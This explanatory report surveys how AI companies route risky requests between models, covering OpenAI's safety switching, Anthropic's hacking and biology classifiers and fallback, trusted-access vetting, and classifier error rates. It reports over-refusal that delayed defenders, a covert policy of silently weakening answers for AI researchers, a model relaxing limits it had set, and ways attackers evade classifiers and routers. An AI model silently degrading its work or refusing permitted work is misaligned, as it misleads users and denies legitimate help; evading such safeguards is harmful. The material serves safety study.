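Outside testers have been less positive than OpenAI about ChatGPT's protection of vulnerable users. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing in which it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The verdict covers the whole product, not just any routing it uses.

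OpenAI had already begun to sort users by age as well as by message. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a more protected version of ChatGPT for anyone the company identifies as under 18. If the system cannot determine someone's age with confidence, it treats them as a minor. This default deliberately favors safety over adults' access to the standard version, which they can regain by verifying their age.

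### The system in late 2026

OpenAI has largely stopped switching models automatically for difficult questions but still does so for safety. In December 2025 it stopped sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It did the same for the paid Plus and Pro plans in September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announcing that change state that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

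That sentence leaves out which messages cause a switch and which model takes over. The "safety purposes" could include distress, dangerous requests such as help with hacking, or both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, for business and university customers, mentions safety routing only from "legacy models", which would fit a system that mainly moves people off older models. OpenAI's help page for ordinary users, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, explains in detail what happens when someone reaches a usage limit but doesn't cover safety switches. Users know little more about what triggers a switch than when Lex complained.

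Meanwhile, OpenAI has put more effort into giving the model that answers more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. If someone describes suicidal plans on Monday and asks an innocent-sounding question about medicines on Tuesday, the model can take Monday's conversation into account.

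The summaries can help where switching models can't, when neither the router nor the more careful model has any reason to think a question is dangerous. In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI again didn't give the underlying rates. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about what a person said.

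In May 2026, OpenAI also began letting adults name a trusted contact. If automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT may notify the contact and encourage them to check in. In an emergency, alerting a person may help more than choosing which model responds.

### Tiers of review in health care

Hospitals have long escalated cases in a similar way. A nurse may handle a simple problem but pass a harder one to a doctor, who calls a specialist if necessary. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of AI agents based on this hierarchy and tested it on medical safety questions.

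One agent reads the case and recruits others to play roles that suit it, such as nurse, cardiologist or ethicist. A router then assigns each recruit to one of three tiers. Every agent that reviews the case rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and says whether to escalate. One vote is enough to escalate the case, although the agents in the next tier can send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the answer.

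The researchers compared this system with ten other methods. Some used a single agent, for instance with worked examples or safety instructions, and others had several agents vote or debate. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Higher numbers are better.

| Test | Model alone | Best rival method | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
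| Red Teaming | 48.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| SafetyBench | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical Triage | 53.2 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-Safety | 84.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

The tiered system came first on all five tests, but most of its leads are small. Its range of results overlaps with the runner-up's on every test except triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). Triage is the most convincing result, with a gain of 8.8 points over the model alone, but adding explicit safety instructions to a single agent also gained 3.9 points. When the researchers compared the system with rival methods' best results with any of three underlying models, it led on four of the five tests.

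These results only weakly support OpenAI's kind of routing, because every method in the table used the same model. The improvement came from having more agents examine the case. An operator could get some of the same benefit by having a second agent check risky answers, while letting the user keep the model they chose.

The system often flagged cases for human review when its agents were more than 90% confident, mostly because they were confident that the risk was high or critical. A router that escalated only when it was unsure would not have sent those cases to a doctor. In a separate study of triage, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, a much larger gain than the tiers achieved over rival methods.

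Kim and colleagues also found that results improved by more than 2% when they put more advanced models in the first tiers, whereas cost-saving systems such as FrugalGPT start with a cheap model. Removing the first tier hurt results more than removing either of the others. If the first tier fails to recognize that a case is dangerous, the case may never reach the more capable agents above it.

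## Why do AI companies send dangerous requests to a less capable model?

OpenAI sent distressed users to models it considered more careful. Anthropic instead switches to a less capable model for dangerous requests, such as those that could help with a cyberattack.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This kept those skills from criminals, but people who wanted help with contracts, spreadsheets or ordinary programming couldn't use the model either. Fallback offered a way to serve these people without helping criminals. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and had an older model answer the requests where Fable's extra ability would be dangerous.

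The benefits of a wide release can be large. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 in early testing to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day. A team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release the model, and a company that wants to sell its best model has an incentive to conclude that its safeguards are ready. The launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

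Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off suggest that fallback reduces danger more for some tasks than for others. In one test, Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times and Opus 5 131 times. In another, the models had to find flaws in fully patched open-source software and begin to exploit them. They found flaws about equally often (in 78.7% of attempts for Mythos 5.1 and 79.4% for Opus 5), but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4.

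A user moved from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5 would lose much of the help with building attacks but almost none of the help with finding flaws. Flagged hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8, however, so the loss of help with attacks is probably larger. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every hacking test Anthropic ran, and the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only for requests the classifiers catch.

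### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose someone gives Fable 5.1 the code of a web server and asks for a program that breaks into it. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal numbers as it processes text, checks all traffic for signs of hacking. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the request.

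Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that other AI systems generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check the user's latest message as well as files, search results, stored memories and anything else the model reads. A web page can therefore trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The classifiers can also stop an answer that Fable has already begun to write.

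At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic sent flagged requests in all these areas to Opus 4.8.

The biology classifier was much broader than earlier ones, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic had become concerned about well-resourced groups using its models for risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialized protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a weapons designer might word the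 request exactly as a gene therapist would.

Distillation poses a different danger, because each answer may be harmless but a large collection of them lets a competitor build a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning instead of sending them to Opus, probably because a weaker model's reasoning is still useful training material.

In the other areas, Claude reruns the flagged request on an Opus model in the same conversation. Users see a notice explaining the switch and a label on the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. ChatGPT's router switched models without such a notice.

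Users can turn off automatic switching, but they still don't get Fable's answer to a flagged request. The conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, switching is off until they set it up, and a flagged request returns a reason for stopping instead of an answer.

Anthropic also charges users for biology, distillation and AI-development requests that its classifiers block before Fable produces any output. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It chose these categories because they have the lowest false-alarm rates, but a biologist with a harmless question can still be charged for both the blocked request and the Opus reply.

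Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time could miss these attacks.

### Four categories of hacking request

Blocking everything related to hacking would stop programmers from securing their own software, so Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

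| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network to test its defenses | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that run on a public server | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
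| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in a program | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit. The categories depend on which side benefits more and how much damage could follow. Even some prohibited techniques have legitimate defensive uses. For example, a security team may try to evade its own antivirus software to test it. Anthropic still prohibits help with this because attackers use the technique often and the potential damage is high.

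In the high-risk category, the same action can be a crime or a paid job. Companies hire specialists to break into their own networks by imitating criminals. According to Anthropic, the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a classifier that reads only the conversation usually can't check either.

Searching for a vulnerability, or security flaw, originally counted as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find it, and high-risk if only a model like Fable could. This is a sensible measure of added danger, because an attacker gains little from help that is available elsewhere. It also means that a restriction is no longer justified once a freely available model catches up, because it would then hinder defenders who use Fable and barely slow down attackers, who could use the other model.

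But this rule is hard for a classifier to apply, because it may be unclear whether another model could have found a flaw, even after Fable has found it. Fable 5.1, released in September, has a simpler rule. It may look for flaws in source code, which people write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

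A classifier can check this much more easily, but the rule can misjudge both attackers and legitimate users. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software as easily as its maintainers can. A hospital that wants to check a medical device may have only the compiled program, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs for flaws. Misjudging attackers may not matter much, since Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's test.

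### The arrangement in late 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the same basic design of one model with two sets of safeguards. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as before.

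The table shows where a flagged request goes, based on the rules for Fable and those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive hacking | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
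| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 5 can replace Fable 5 for biology but not for hacking, because Anthropic judges each ability separately. It considers Opus 5 worse than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so it lets Opus 5 answer most biology questions. But it considers Opus 5 good enough at hacking to need its own fallback model. This is better than using one "safe" model for everything, because a biologist gets the most capable model that Anthropic considers acceptable for biology.

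The system becomes harder to maintain as models improve. Opus 5.5 needed biology classifiers similar to Fable's because it was better at biology than Opus 5. Anthropic has to judge each new model's abilities in every area, and if it underestimates them, it could use a dangerous model as the fallback.

### Choosing a model by who is asking

OpenAI faced a similar problem in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, a rating for models that could meaningfully enable real-world harm. Paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access for developers, who could have automated its use on a large scale.

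OpenAI introduced trusted access for high-risk security work. The model and safeguards that people get depend partly on who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. GPT-5.3-Codex refuses clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords, and automated monitors look for suspicious activity. But neither the model nor the monitors can determine the purpose of a request that an honest user and a criminal would word the same way.

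Checking users' identities can help a company decide who gets the stronger model. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same attack program, of whom 9,900 are defenders and 100 are criminals, and nothing in their messages tells them apart. A router that reads only the messages must treat everyone the same, however good its classifier is, so it either helps 100 criminals or denies full help to 9,900 defenders. Now suppose the company vets users, and 60% of the defenders pass but only 2% of the criminals do. The strong model then helps 5,940 defenders and 2 criminals, and the other 3,960 defenders and 98 criminals get the weaker model.

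Anthropic grants trusted access separately for each field. When it launched Fable 5, it offered selected defenders a version of Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted, and planned to give some biologists a version with only the biology safeguards lifted. A virologist doesn't need help breaking into networks, so providing that help would add risk for no benefit. Anthropic now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and had expanded both by the time it released Mythos 5.2.

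Companies can also restrict what people can do with the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Business customers can use the stronger model to find flaws, but they don't get an open-ended conversation in which they could ask it for an attack.

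Trusted access has its own weaknesses. A vetted employee can use the less restricted model to commit crimes, or a criminal can gain access to it by stealing the employee's account. Vetting also favors people who can prove they belong to a recognized organization. An independent researcher, or the only IT worker at a small charity, may have an equally good reason to ask but less proof of it. Fallback is less unfair than refusal to people who fail the vetting, because they can still get some help from the weaker model.

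A user's identity can also affect the ordinary classifiers. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to help reduce false alarms, but has not said what they are. Two people could send the same message and get answers from different models. This could make routing more accurate, but it would also make an unexpected switch harder for users to understand.

OpenAI has restricted access to its more recent models too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but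 let only a limited group of testers use its full power. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company was being especially cautious after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Critical hacking abilities. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's remaining safety switches apply to hacking requests.

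### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard for requests about frontier AI development, which means work on the most advanced models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable would answer these requests itself instead of falling back to another model, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card.

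Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

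thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably use Fable more than most customers do, so the true share would have been lower, but still far above 0.03%.

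Anthropic defended the restriction itself as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement on why it hid the restriction. If people can see a safeguard, they can test different wordings until one gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said it could release one quickly with very few false alarms.

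This is a reasonable technical argument, since a visible switch gives an attacker immediate feedback on every attempt. But a hidden safeguard does more damage each time it makes a mistake. A user who sees that Opus has answered can check the work more carefully or ask another company's model, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work or build on worse code. Even users the safeguard never affected would have had to wonder whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened.

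Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the launch. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as hacking and biology requests already did. The company also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. It then revised the system card and noted in the change log that the safeguard now triggers fallback to an Opus model.

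The reversal addressed the secrecy but not Howard's complaint about power. Under fallback, outside developers still can't get Fable's help with some AI research that Anthropic can do with its own models. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. The current restriction covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing specialized AI chips and the infrastructure for training a model on many computers. Anthropic's help pages list verification programs for security specialists and biologists who want fewer restrictions, but none for AI developers.

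### Switching models in the middle of a task

A visible switch can still cause problems when an agent is partway through a long task. After a fallback, Claude stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Suppose Fable is updating a company's software in 40 steps, and at step 12 it opens a file containing a sample of a computer virus. If the classifier flags the file, Opus may carry out the remaining 28 steps, even though most of them have nothing to do with hacking. Switching back to Fable may not help. Anthropic warns that the classifier can flag the same material again while it remains in the conversation.

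Switches like this can lower the quality of ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on command-line tasks, although both are the same underlying model. paddo attributes the gap to hacking safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Users also complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July after US export controls. According to paddo, outside testers found that the model was unchanged, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

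Switching models can also affect how safely an agent behaves. For its system card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated its automated behavioral tests with the safeguards turned on. An AI investigator put each model through about 720 simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior, and another model scored the results. When a classifier flagged a conversation with Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 could take over if the topic was hacking, and Opus 5 could take over if it was biology or AI research. Mythos 5.1 had every classifier except the one for hacking, and its flagged conversations ended instead of moving to another model.

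Anthropic found that fallback caused "minor regressions" on several measures. It attributes them to the model that takes over, which is less aligned (less likely to behave as its developer intends) and continues the conversation in its own way. This explanation probably applies more to Opus 4.8 than to Opus 5, because Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the main behavioral tests.

Anthropic adds that the weaker model is also less able to help someone who wants to do harm. At scores this low, measures such as cooperation with misuse mostly reflect a model's willingness to give slight help, not how dangerous that help is, so the score could rise slightly while actual harm falls. This is a good argument for using fallback to prevent misuse, but it doesn't apply to accidents. A model needs no special skill to delete the wrong database, so switching an agent to the weaker model after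 a false alarm could make damage more likely without preventing any misuse.

The experiment can't show how large this effect is. Mythos 5.1 had different classifiers from Fable 5.1 as well as no fallback. A model can't misbehave after a conversation ends, so some of the regression may come simply from continuing the conversation. The investigator also simulated every tool result, so no model took over a half-finished job on a real computer. A better test would interrupt the same harmless tasks at the same step, let either Fable or Opus finish them, and compare the mistakes.

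Anthropic could reduce the disruption by returning to Fable automatically after the flagged step, much as OpenAI's router chose a model for each message. But an attacker could then get the dangerous part of a program from Opus and have Fable improve it later under an innocent description. Keeping Opus for the rest of the conversation makes this harder, but it also gives worse help to users whose requests were harmless.

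## How often is a task's risk misjudged, and what do the errors cost?

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. It flags 95 requests correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of its flags would be right.

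In general, the share of flags that are right is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When danger is rare, f matters far more than r. A classifier that caught all 100 dangerous requests with 1% false alarms would still be wrong on 99% of its flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

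Running two classifiers in sequence, as Anthropic does for hacking, makes low error rates easier to reach. Suppose a fast classifier catches 98% of dangerous requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. A slower, more accurate classifier then checks only the flagged requests, about 20,000 in every million, and keeps 97% of the dangerous ones while clearing 95% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 95% of dangerous requests and flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The second classifier can't catch dangerous requests that the first one missed, because it checks only what the first one flags.

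A classifier can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. With a 1% false alarm rate, about 105 harmless users get a worse answer for each dangerous request the classifier catches. That is worthwhile if the danger is a biological weapon, but not if it is a rude joke.

Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. A company can estimate its false alarms by having people read a sample of flagged requests. But the first classifier in this example leaves five misses among nearly 990,000 unflagged requests, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 requests to find each miss. The practical alternative is to test the classifier on known dangerous requests, which may not resemble the ones criminals send.

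### The safety margin

A company that could put a number on both kinds of error would flag a request whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is now the chance that this particular request is dangerous, M is the harm from a miss and F is the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag anything with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Almost every request just above that line is harmless. It can therefore be reasonable to block requests that are very probably innocent, and this is the purpose of a safety margin.

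According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look "very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifiers. Anthropic made this safety margin, within which requests are blocked though probably harmless, much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against people who try to trick the classifiers, because a minor trick may only unlock a request inside it.

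Widening a classifier's coverage can cause more false alarms. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. Before restoring it on July 1, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

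Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other companies, could write the same demonstration. If so, programmers got more false alarms so that a classifier could block something attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the discovery down, but also in avoiding a classifier that annoyed its customers.

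A company can reduce false alarms either by narrowing the margin, which lets more dangerous requests through, or by building a classifier that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately, which doesn't have to let more through. For the biology update in August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. It says the results improved because the classifier can now make finer distinctions. This is plausible, but the 85% fall in biology fallbacks isn't enough to confirm it, because narrowing the margin could have produced the same fall.

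### How often Fable 5 fell back

Several organizations measured how often Fable 5's classifiers intervened. Their results range from under 5% to nearly 100%, mainly because they counted different things. The outside figures come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

| Measured by | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback |
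| Artificial Analysis | About 8% | Tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of 10 tests |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Long tasks for agents |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks after the update |

These figures all include both justified and unjustified interventions, but the outside testers used exam questions and sample tasks, so most of the interventions they saw were probably false alarms.

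Anthropic's figure is low partly because most people don't ask about biology or hacking. It counts sessions, each of which can include many requests. If each session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean the classifiers flagged only about 0.26% of requests.

The effect varied by field in Vals AI's results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals AI marked them as failures. The difference is the share of questions that were flagged and then answered correctly by Opus, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, marking flagged tasks as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

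The false alarms lowered the score only slightly on this test when Opus answered. The score of 93.18% was the second highest, even though Opus had answered more than a third of the questions. The effect may be larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The flagged tasks may have been harder, but Opus 4.8 also did worse than Fable 5 when tested alone, passing 15.8%.

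thezvi argues that critics compared Fable 5 with the wrong alternative. Anthropic was never going to release the model to everyone without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is a good reason to think that most users gained from the launch. It doesn't show that the margin was the right size, and it doesn't help developers who hadn't set up a fallback. The argument also becomes weaker whenever another company offers an equally capable model with fewer false alarms.

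Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's later statement that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August reduction again, because Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

On the blog of the software company Waxell, Kelly quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kelly also describes this as a 60% cut in false positives, but the measures differ because a classifier would also intervene less often if it missed more real attacks.

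### What Anthropic has published about misses

Anthropic has published results on how well its classifiers catch hacking requests. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade them, according to SC Media. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again when the system blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

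In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on harmful examples from every category of hacking they are meant to block. The classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning their score can't improve, but they could still miss some harmful requests. For example, if a classifier caught all 1,000 examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

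Anthropic's August update did not include a miss rate for either the old or the new biology classifier. This is the more worrying omission, because the company considers misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. A detailed breakdown might show attackers which topics to try, but a single overall figure on a private test would help them very little, and it would show whether the 85% reduction also reduced safety.

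Anthropic measured false alarms on programming more realistically, using real conversations instead of invented ones. It sampled security-related conversations that people had with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. However, if the language model misclassified some defensive conversations as dangerous, the test would exclude them and miss any false alarms they would have triggered.

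### The cost to defenders

False alarms fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests come from security specialists, and a classifier flags 30% of their requests but only 0.1% of everyone else's. It flags just 0.4% of requests overall, but the specialists lose access to the best model for almost a third of theirs.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for the security research group Cisco Talos, complains that defenders lose time when a model refuses to explain an attack or decode malicious software. The title refers to this lost time. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response.

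Hugging Face could switch because its business includes hosting such models, but many organizations couldn't. Attackers can start with a model that has few restrictions. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready.

Anthropic replies that it knew the false alarms would be frustrating but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Its rules classify incident response, log analysis and taking malicious software apart to study it as benign uses, so blocking them is a classifier error. Anthropic also lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted specialists fewer restrictions. Vetting is reasonable for a company with a permanent security team but less useful to one that discovers it needs access on the day of an attack.

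Bianco also argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now get little in return for accepting restrictions. But defenders can use open models too, so they lose little if the gap is small, and if it is large, restricting the best models does hold attackers back. The complaint is therefore most convincing about delay and unpredictability. A team can more easily plan around a model that never helps with malicious software than around one that usually helps but refuses during an emergency.

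### Why risk is hard to read from text

Some false alarms are unavoidable because, as with the paracetamol question, the wording of a request may not reveal why someone wants the answer. In biology, harmless and harmful projects may even involve the same work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either could look like an attempt to make a poison or a weapon.

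A request's topic is an unreliable guide to its danger too, as the history student's question about nerve gas showed.

Risk can also build up over several messages, none of which is alarming alone. Anthropic tests this with simulated users who gradually reveal that they are running a deceptive political campaign. They may ask the model for ordinary office tasks, such as editing text, sorting social media posts or fixing a bug. In one case, the model helped with the legitimate messaging but refused to write a posting schedule and invent account histories that would make the accounts look independent. A classifier that judged each message separately might not have flagged anything before that point, and attackers can exploit this by splitting up their requests.

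The model's own judgement can also weaken during a long conversation. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A router that checks only the opening message would miss both problems.

### Cost-saving routers and harmful requests

RouteLLM, the cost router that sent self-harm and harassment requests disproportionately to its weak model, also did poorly on requests for harmful help. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave three versions of it 50 harmful prompts each from AdvBench, a standard safety test. The strong model was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the weak one was Mistral-7B, a small open model.

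The three routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to GPT-4o, while a coin toss would have sent about half. Mistral-7B complied with every prompt, and GPT-4o refused all of them when the researchers used no special tricks. The router that sent 4% would have produced 48 harmful answers, compared with about 25 for a coin toss and none for GPT-4o alone.

The routers seem to have relied on the topic of a request. They sent almost every programming problem to GPT-4o, even simple exercises that Mistral-7B could have solved just as well. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or programming keywords to requests on other subjects, such as writing and role-play, 98% of the routing decisions changed on average.

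It is less clear why harmful prompts went to the weak model. The paper reports that most of them closely resembled examples in the routers' training data, but it is inconsistent about which model those examples favored. One possible reason is that people comparing two answers rarely reward a refusal, so a router trained on their preferences learns that the strong model is no better than the weak one when it refuses.

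Two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock service also differed widely. The one choosing between two Meta models sent 69.3% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model, while the one choosing between two Anthropic models sent only 10%. (69.3% can't be an exact share of 50 prompts, so the paper must have calculated or recorded that result differently.) The paper doesn't report how often Anthropic's smaller model complied with harmful prompts, so the 10% figure is not necessarily bad.

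The study can't show how often today's routers fail, because it used only 50 prompts and all of its models are now old. A current cheap model would probably refuse many of the plain requests that Mistral-7B answered. The study also didn't test any router designed for safety. But it does show that a less capable model is not automatically a safe fallback, since Mistral-7B was the weaker and more dangerous model.

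### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

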